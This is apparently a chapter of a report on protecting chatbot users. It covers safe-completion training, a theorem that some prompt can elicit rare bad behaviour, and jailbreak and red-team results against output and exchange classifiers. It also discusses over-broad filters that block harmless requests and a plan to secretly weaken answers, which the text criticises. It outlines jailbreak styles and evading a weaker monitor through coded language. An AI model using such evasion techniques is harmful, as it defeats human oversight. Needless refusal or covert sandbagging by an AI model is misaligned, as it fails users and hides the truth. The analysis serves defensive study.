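where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe answer earns more if it helps with the harmless part of the request or suggests an alternative. This should make wording less important, because rewording a request doesn't make a dangerous answer any safer.

On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, but a controlled comparison also found an improvement on ambiguous requests. Unsafe answers about biology were also less severe, with 14.7% of GPT-5's able to do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Even so, human reviewers using their own judgement rated about 10% of GPT-5's answers to prompts about illicit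 behaviour as unsafe.

Later evidence suggests that wording still matters. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 requests that could serve either a good or a harmful purpose, each in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, some wordings got a safe answer and others an unsafe one. Some of this variation may be random, since most of the models could answer the same wording differently each time, but a user could also get an unsafe answer by asking again. The exact shares are uncertain because the automatic grader disagreed with people about ambiguous requests more than people disagreed with each other.

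GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, had the highest average on a score that combines safety and helpfulness. But its score on the same request differed by an average of 0.27 out of 1 between the best and worst wordings. Among its safe answers the difference was only 0.08, so most of the gap came from wordings that led to an unsafe answer, which scores zero.

Training could still improve this. When Uppaal and colleagues showed models the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer was appropriate, GPT-5.4 was among those that more often chose a limited answer or a refusal. It could often identify the right approach but had failed to follow it in its original answers.

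### A theorem about what training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. They treat a model as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The idea is that a model learns from many sources, some polite and some vicious, and a prompt is evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing.

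The proof works by adding up this evidence. If $\beta$ measures how different the two components are, each sentence typical of the bad one multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly $e^{\beta}$ or more. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million and $\beta$ is 5. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so after three sentences they are more than three to one in favour of bad behaviour. In general, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of

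$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is long enough, where $\epsilon$ is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad component. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer adds only $13.8/\beta$ sentences, or fewer than three when $\beta$ is 5.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. In their experiment, a chat version of Llama 2 began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the theoretical prediction. Preliminary measurements also suggested that chat training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would partly cancel the benefit. A protective system prompt lengthens the prompt an attacker needs but doesn't remove the guarantee. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies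 count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text.

The theorem has important limits. It assumes that the bad component stays bad after any prompt and stays distinct from the good one, but real models may not have such separate components. It covers only the next sentence, while help with a dangerous project usually requires a long, accurate answer. The experiments tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and used a specially trained model to stand in for the bad component because nobody can extract the real one. Most importantly for ordinary users, proving that a prompt exists doesn't show that anyone will find it.

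It also doesn't apply if the behaviour has a probability of exactly zero. Developers can try to get closer to zero by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, part of the International AI Safety Report, note that this may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Removing data would be a poor way to protect a distressed user, since a chatbot needs no specialist knowledge to agree with someone's worst thoughts about themselves.

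*Mission Impossible* (2024), a later attempt at a similar proof, concludes that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but it assumes that the attacker can find prompts that shift the model's answers a certain distance towards harmful ones. It therefore assumes much of the attacker's power that it sets out to prove. Neither theorem shows how hard a current product is to jailbreak, but Wolf and colleagues give a good reason not to treat a very low rate of bad behaviour as a guarantee. Their result concerns what the model writes, so it doesn't rule out protection by a filter that can withhold the answer.

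### Rising effort, for some subjects

Ordinary users have got past refusals just by rephrasing or giving a reason, and people who want a more elaborate method can copy one. Some of the attack components that worked in FAR.AI's tests came from public forums and code repositories, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find such material in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

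Jailbreaking the best-defended systems for help with biological weapons now takes experts hours instead of minutes. If jailbreaks became that much harder on every subject, unskilled people would need more than a few attempts. So far, progress has been uneven. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even within one prohibited subject, a system might refuse some malicious requests and answer others without any jailbreak.

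The Institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. That would make user safety harder to protect, because people have many harmless reasons to ask about food, medication, loneliness and sex. A company can block detailed questions about weaponising a virus while hindering only a small number of researchers, but blocking detailed questions about calories would fail a large share of its users.

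Training alone doesn't explain the progress on biology, either. The Institute credits both better safety training and additional layers of protection, including monitors that check conversations as they happen. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results in its tests to more than a year of investment in layered defences. The rising effort weakens the premise about unskilled users but supports the conclusion, because part of the improvement came from controls outside the model.

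### What a model can find out about the user

Models can ask questions and use context. If someone asks about the maximum dose of a medicine, a model can ask whether it's for a child, or notice an earlier message about nursing exams. Doing this is often better than refusing, and it usually gives the model more information than a single request would.

But the user's answers are also just text, so a 14-year-old who wants a restricted response can claim to be 19. A company could check the user's age and give the model the result to act on, but that check would happen outside the model. A developer could also train the model to treat everyone as a possible 14-year-old, but it would then treat adults like children.

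A model's questions work better with people who have no reason to lie, including many people in distress. Someone who mentions feeling hopeless may answer honestly when the model asks whether they are safe. The model's inability to verify what users tell it is therefore a bigger problem for preventing misuse than for supporting a user who wants help. It is still a serious problem when the user is hiding something or doesn't see themselves as at risk.

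Safe-completion training, which grades the model's answers, works well when an answer is dangerous whoever receives it, but is limited when the harm depends on the user. A strict diet plan may be fine for one adult and harmful to another who has an eating disorder, and a grader that sees only the text of the conversation may be unable to tell which of them is asking.

For some content, it makes no difference who the user is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce sexual material involving children, because that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. In a reply to them, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right and is compatible with the argument here, which concludes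 only that user safety must depend *partly* on controls outside the model.

### What an account's history adds

A company can judge an account on hundreds of requests instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes finding misuse afterwards much easier than training a model to prevent it. Analysts can take their time, and they may already know of an attack that used the model's output.

Extra requests could make harmful intent much easier to detect. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning serious harm, and that person is three times as likely as anyone else to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability of harmful intent to only about 3 in 100,000. If ten such requests were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise it to about 37%, because they would multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

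Real requests are not independent, since a vaccine researcher who asks one worrying question will probably ask nine more. The true probability would therefore be much lower than 37%, and even 37% would justify a human review rather than a ban. Still, no amount of training would let a model get the same evidence from a single message.

Account history is weak evidence against a careful attacker, who can open new accounts or spread requests among several companies. It should be more useful for someone in distress, who often has no reason to hide. If a person has written about despair for weeks, that history gives the company grounds to doubt that tonight's question is only for a short story. The model lacks this evidence if it receives only tonight's conversation.

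A company that has this information may not use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how well their monitoring worked.

### Classifiers can be fooled too

A classifier is also a trained model, often a language model, so it too misses some attacks. *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), an unfinished paper, argues that a perfect jailbreak classifier is impossible and that a weaker model cannot consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. The UK AI Security Institute describes a practical version of this problem, in which an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language that a weaker monitor does not understand. Adding a classifier may therefore seem pointless if training can't make the chat model itself reliable.

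But the second system doesn't have to be perfect to help. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both systems fail, and the probability of that is

$$P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{model fails})$$

If a model fails on 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10% of those failures, 1% of the requests get through. If the prompts that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, so that it misses half of the failures, 5% get through, which is still half as many as without the classifier. Companies should measure a classifier on the requests that the model gets wrong, because its overall accuracy could be very misleading.

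Bengio and colleagues call this approach defence in depth. They describe every current technique as flawed, but expect layers of them to offer much stronger protection than any one alone. Some layers, such as a limit on the number of requests, work the same way however the user words them. The objection supports combining a classifier with other layers rather than relying on the model alone.

### People who use another model

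Companies can control only their own products. Hadley points out that someone running an open model on private hardware needs no account, and no provider can log their use or withdraw their access. The UK AI Security Institute adds that people can cheaply remove such a model's refusals and switch off any monitors supplied with it, and that the developer can't repair copies already in use. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others.

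This seriously limits what outside controls can achieve against malicious use. Their main benefit may be to give governments and defenders time to prepare. In December 2025 the Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a gap it calls an "adaptation buffer". Strong protection on the leading products can therefore delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Attackers who try one model after another also give companies more chances to notice them.

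The objection hardly applies to a distressed user of a mainstream product. It assumes a person who knows what they want and looks for a different model when refused. A teenager whose chat about homework turns into one about self-hatred isn't looking for a less restricted model. The harm would come from the conversation they are already having, and an open model elsewhere doesn't make that conversation safer. Such conversations are common, since the Institute reports that more than one in three UK citizens have turned to AI for company or emotional support.

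A flat refusal is the exception because it can drive a distressed person to a service with weaker safeguards. A control that makes the reply safer and keeps the person talking is much less likely to have that effect.

### The cost to privacy and access

Outside controls can also harm the people they are supposed to protect. To judge an account by its history, a company has to keep and analyse what users confide, and users who know this may confide less. Filters block legitimate work, and identity checks exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are.

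Training a model to refuse still restricts legitimate access, because a model without context can't reliably tell which requests are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a model both to miss misuse and to block innocent requests. Training doesn't have to reduce privacy, though, since a company can train a model to refuse without keeping a record of who asked. This is a strong reason to prefer the least intrusive control that works. A company can also check an answer before showing it without knowing the user's name or storing their history, so it should need a better justification for keeping months of conversations than for running that check.

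A company can also remember an account's conversations without proof of who the user is. That memory may help a user in distress a good deal, because it lets the company notice that they have come back every night for a week with the same fear. Knowing their legal name would add almost nothing.

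## Filters on requests and answers

A classifier, often a smaller language model trained only for this job, scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. The product blocks the text if the score passes a threshold the company has chosen.

### What a classifier checks

An input classifier scores the request before the model answers it. An output classifier scores the answer, and must do so while the model is still writing, because chat products display text as it is generated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an output classifier that estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The answer stops as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever is already on the screen, so even a short delay matters. In one test, a fault in the set-up let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged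 an answer, which made one tester's attack look at first like a universal jailbreak.

Checking the answer helps most when a persona, a nested task or a change of tense disguises the request, because the attacker still needs an answer with usable instructions. Output classifiers did better than input classifiers on kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data.

Input classifiers are still worth having. On a sample of testers' prompts, a model with safety training alone gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

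Separate checks have a weakness, however, because an attacker can disguise the answer too. If the request sets up a private code and the model answers in it, each may look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it. This reasoning is more persuasive than the test results. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on a system with separate checks, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the new one about one time in four.

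### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what content is and isn't allowed. (The constitution that describes Claude's character is a different document.) The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

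A language model without refusal training uses the rules to write many requests, with both harmful and harmless answers. Automated steps then translate and rephrase these examples and add known types of jailbreak, so the classifier learns to detect the subject in many forms. The researchers also add harmless requests written by contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks. Without the rules about permitted content, the classifier would block far too much content related to each prohibited subject.

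Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the share of harmless requests refused.

Over two months, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an early prototype that lacked such limits, for rewards of up to $15,000. They tried to get answers to ten prohibited questions about weapons, and nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

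The next version of the classifiers was usable. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% for Claude alone to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Anthropic then put a protected model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The challenge drew 339 people, who had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody succeeded for five days, but then four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and that it fixed nothing during the week. A real attacker would have neither advantage. Even so, the low success rate of prepared prompts poorly predicted how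 well the system would resist people who could learn from each failure.

A classifier that misses some requests may still stop a long project. The most successful tester of the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project needs ten such answers and each attempt succeeds independently with a 60% chance, the chance of getting them all is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak breaks the independence assumption because one technique works at every step, which is why Anthropic puts so much effort into preventing universal jailbreaks.

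### The cheaper version of January 2026

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the separate checks it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost down with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of numbers describing the activity at a given token, $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model already computes this activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage. When the probe wrongly flags an exchange, this usually uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, so the company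 can make the probe overcautious.

The probe and the classifier also tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so combining them stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers did.

| System | Computing cost, compared with separate checks | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
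| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. A serious weakness here is an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. At the rate for separate checks, the testers would have found about four, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

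The fall in extra computing is much better established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 would take roughly 1% more computing. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but that figure deserves more suspicion. It compares 0.05% with the 0.38% increase from 2025, which amounted to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations and was not statistically significant. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the share of traffic blocked fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems blocked even less.

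No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. But experts working outside the programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found some for the earlier two-stage version. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique later got nearly all of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers on three models. The programme's result therefore depends partly on who the testers were and what tools they had.

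### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a product receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

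$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)f}$$

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate $f$ affects this result far more than the catch rate $c$ does. In the example, raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop about one more harmful request. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would let through about 9,500 more harmless requests, and one in six blocked requests would then be harmful.

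One more harmful request may still be worth stopping if it concerns a weapon. If $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the damage from letting a harmful request through and $B$ the damage from blocking a harmless one, blocking is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If $H$ is 1,000 times $B$, the company should block anything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. About 1 in 100 of the blocked requests in the example are harmful, so blocking them would make sense even though nearly all are innocent. For rude jokes, $H$ is much smaller, and the same classifier would be far too strict.

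The calculation treats $B$ as the same for everyone, but false positives fall mostly on people who work or study on subjects close to prohibited ones. A microbiology student, for example, may have harmless requests blocked every day.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It wants to block the two most dangerous groups, prohibited uses such as making ransomware and high-risk work such as writing code to exploit a flaw. It also blocks a large fraction of the third group, low-risk work that mostly helps defenders. The fourth group is plainly harmless and includes ordinary debugging and questions about past attacks. Anthropic expects to block some of these requests by mistake.

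The margin protects against jailbreaks as well as errors. A trick that lowers a request's score a little may get it past the threshold, but the request is then likely to be one of the harmless ones near the edge. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of this minor kind, including the one that led to the export controls. A wide margin also causes disputes about what counts as a jailbreak, because people can use the term for a trick that only unblocks routine work.

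At its launch in June, Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the product sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of refusing it, and notified the user. This fallback reduced $B$ in the formula above, the damage from a false positive, so the company could justify flagging requests that were much less likely to cause harm. It sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

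According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely by subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a response from the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

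*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected findings from independent testers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Vals AI's results also show how much a fallback model can help. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers blocked, and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. The fallback is less useful to someone who is paying for Fable 5 or trying to measure its performance.

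The filters made attacks harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. A public reward programme, which mostly tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. However, participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute also needed only hours to get answers to single questions.

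The classifiers can also act late. In a test of software exploitation with no jailbreak attempt, they flagged 407 of 410 runs (99%), but only after 27 turns on average. That is an excellent result if the dangerous part comes at the end, but less so if the earlier turns were already useful to an attacker.

### The degradation that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with a fourth restriction. If a request seemed to concern the development of advanced language models, such as the design of systems for training them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The company planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (thezvi,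 *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards, and its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Neither explains why the restriction had to be secret. The best argument for secrecy is that an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else, but may not notice a poor answer.

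Researchers and developers objected within hours. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the next day Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others.

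The critics were right to object to the secrecy, whether or not the restriction itself was justified. Every classifier has false positives, and 0.03% of traffic is 300 requests in every million. A legitimate user among them would have received bad work with no reason to distrust it, and might have built on it. They also couldn't have reported an error they didn't know about, so the company would have lost one of its main ways of finding its mistakes. And once people know that a model is sometimes made to give worse answers, they have reason to suspect this whenever they get a poor answer, though the great majority of poor answers have ordinary causes.

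### Making the biology filter more precise

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. On August 7 it replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained it on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical work.

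The 85% reduction counts all fallbacks, so some of those that disappeared may have been correct. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate for this. But the original classifier blocked so much everyday biology that most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably mistaken. The reduction also suggests that many of the June false positives came from how broadly the company had drawn its rules and were not necessary for safety. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, by then to Claude Opus 5, except for professionals with verified access.

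### Later models and other filters

Later releases kept the same basic arrangement. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) again describes a public model with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, alongside Mythos 5.1, a version with different safeguards.

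The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage filter looks for a dangerous subject, while the first stage of Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Looking for a subject probably sends more homework questions to the second stage, but this only adds computation. The greater risk is that a disguised request could hide its subject altogether, and the stronger second check would never run.

A company without its own trained classifier can instead ask a general model to judge each request. This is easy to set up but less precise, as Xin and colleagues found when OpenAI's o3 produced false positives in their tests. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from instructions alone. The classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run.

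Asking a general model to check for misuse makes more sense after the answer, when a mistake doesn't block anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds, naming the kind of harm, if any, and giving a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, since it would stop about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, but a company can review the worst of the flagged conversations first. The comparison with another classifier can't reveal harm that both missed, but Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other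 methods had not identified.

Anthropic's most heavily tested filters do not cover the harms most likely to reach an ordinary user. The June system card reported that Fable 5's underlying model had got worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai, and promised to address it in training later. A system prompt protects less well than a trained classifier, and it covers only the company's own product. Across all harmful request types in Anthropic's standard tests, Fable 5 gave an unsafe answer 1.5% of the time with that prompt and 3.1% of the time without any system prompt.

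Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company's choice of safeguards, and the testing it gives them, determine whether people can turn its AI to cyberattacks or biological weapons. In June the company released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad because it wanted to release the model sooner. Waiting for more precise filters would have spared users many false positives and given testers more time, but it would have delayed the benefits for everyone whose requests the filters didn't affect.

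### What to tell a user whose request is blocked

A product should at least tell users that a filter acted and, if another model wrote the answer, which one, so that they can judge how far to trust it. Fable 5's web and mobile apps gave this notice from the start for most subjects. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to another model appeared in a separate log, and testers had to search for it. Someone about to run the code needs the notice next to the answer.

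It also helps to tell users the general subject of the block. Someone who learns that a biology filter flagged their question about a blood test can recognize the mistake and report it or go elsewhere. If they get only a vague refusal, they may conclude that they asked for something wrong. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API receive a category with each block and, by default, no fallback answer. Their own customers see the reason only if the developer builds a way to show it.

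More detail than this starts to help attackers. Showing a score, or the phrase that raised it, would let someone adjust a request until it passed, much as the automatic grader helped participants in the 2025 demonstration. Naming only the subject reveals much less, since the attacker already knows what the request was about. A company can therefore tell users that something was blocked, and the general reason, while keeping the exact boundary private.

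A notice about cybersecurity can be brief and technical, but a notice in that style would be a bad reply to someone who has just written about wanting to die. Telling them that a system has flagged their message could feel like an accusation and end the conversation. The reply should respond to what they said, offer a way to reach a person who can help, and make clear that they can keep talking. If the product is withholding some details, the reply can state that plainly without blaming them.

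## Limits on accounts, age checks and verified access

A filter checks each request or answer individually. Other controls act on the account, based on what its owner has done over hours or weeks, or what the company knows about who they are. Some of these controls make a long attack impractical, while others mainly protect people who are young or in distress.

### Counting requests and refusals

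A company can enforce a usage limit by counting an account's requests without reading them, so the user loses almost no privacy.

A count of refused requests is more informative. If a product suspends an account for the day after ten refusals, an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting an answer before the suspension. A rewording that works half the time has a 99.9% chance and usually needs no more than two tries. In the company's records, a user who succeeds that quickly looks like anyone else who rephrased a question after a refusal.

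Such a limit is therefore a serious obstacle to long automated searches such as Best-of-N, and PAIR, which uses up to 90 queries per request, would often reach it too. But a persona or nested prompt may work at the first attempt and leave no refusals to count. Even against long searches, how well the limit works depends on how easily people can open accounts, because using 100 accounts raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 63%.

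Account limits mainly hurt people whose harmless work resembles something prohibited. In Claude Fable 5's first weeks, a student revising for a biology exam could have been blocked ten times in an hour. A company that counts every block towards a suspension punishes users for its own classifier's mistakes. It would do better to count only the blocks it is confident about, and to slow an account down before suspending it.

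### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced graduated penalties for trying to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. ChatGPT now interrupts these attempts with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user towards help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

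A pause has an advantage over an immediate ban because it gives someone who is worried about their own behaviour a chance to stop and get help. Account penalties are easiest to justify for child sexual abuse material, since no stated purpose makes a request for it acceptable. In cybersecurity, a tester and a criminal may make the same requests, so the company would have to guess which one to suspend.

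Mistakes are possible even in the easy case. On the same day, OpenAI offered vetted organisations a free image classifier. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing one and still find about as many abusive ones. Two companies that tried it were fal and invideo AI. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, though some of the other 28% may have been material already known to the authorities. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These are good results for a tool used to select images for human review, but they would not justify closing accounts automatically. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to settle in advance who reviews reports, what action to take against users and who can make that decision.

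Text can also mislead a classifier, because a survivor describing what happened to them may use many of the same words as an offender. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to survivors' disclosures.

A wrongly suspended user needs to know what the company thinks they did and to reach a person who can examine the evidence. Removing the conversation makes sense when the content may be illegal, but it leaves the user with little evidence, so a fair appeal depends on the company keeping its own copy. This reduces the user's privacy, because a stranger may then read the conversation. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. This should help catch people who move to another service after a ban, but one company's mistake could also affect a user on other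 services, which makes a working appeal more important.

### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The system uses the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The company says the system defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person discusses as a signal.

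Account limits, age checks and verified access do not detect jailbreaks. Age prediction changes which rules a jailbreak has to bypass. This matters most for persona modulation, because the rules for teenagers are much stricter on role-play.

An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age, and stops predicting that user's age. This division is sensible because OpenAI, which holds the conversations, never receives the ID. The user still has to trust another company with an image of their face, though, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many misjudged adults objected to giving more personal details to correct the system's error.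 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI acknowledging in advance that the policy was "a privacy compromise for adults", though one it thought worthwhile.

OpenAI's help page says its age prediction is imperfect but gives no error rate. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users, misjudging even 1% of them would give nine million adults the teenage version until they prove their age.

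The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) provides the best independent evidence on the opposite error. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Part of the institute's funding comes from industry, including the makers of some products it rates, but Common Sense Media states in *Youth AI Safety Institute* that the institute has complete editorial independence.

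Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They talked about puberty, summer camp and homework, and told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies gave the user's age as 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide. OpenAI says users get some added protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than teenagers get. A seven-day test can't show what would have happened by the fourteenth day. There is also good reason not to treat one sentence as proof of age, since an adult may be joking or writing in character. But two weeks is a long time for a child in trouble. An adult placed in the teenage version by mistake can leave it with a selfie, so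 switching the account first and checking afterwards would risk less harm. It would also fit OpenAI's own rule for when it is unsure.

### Parental controls and alerts

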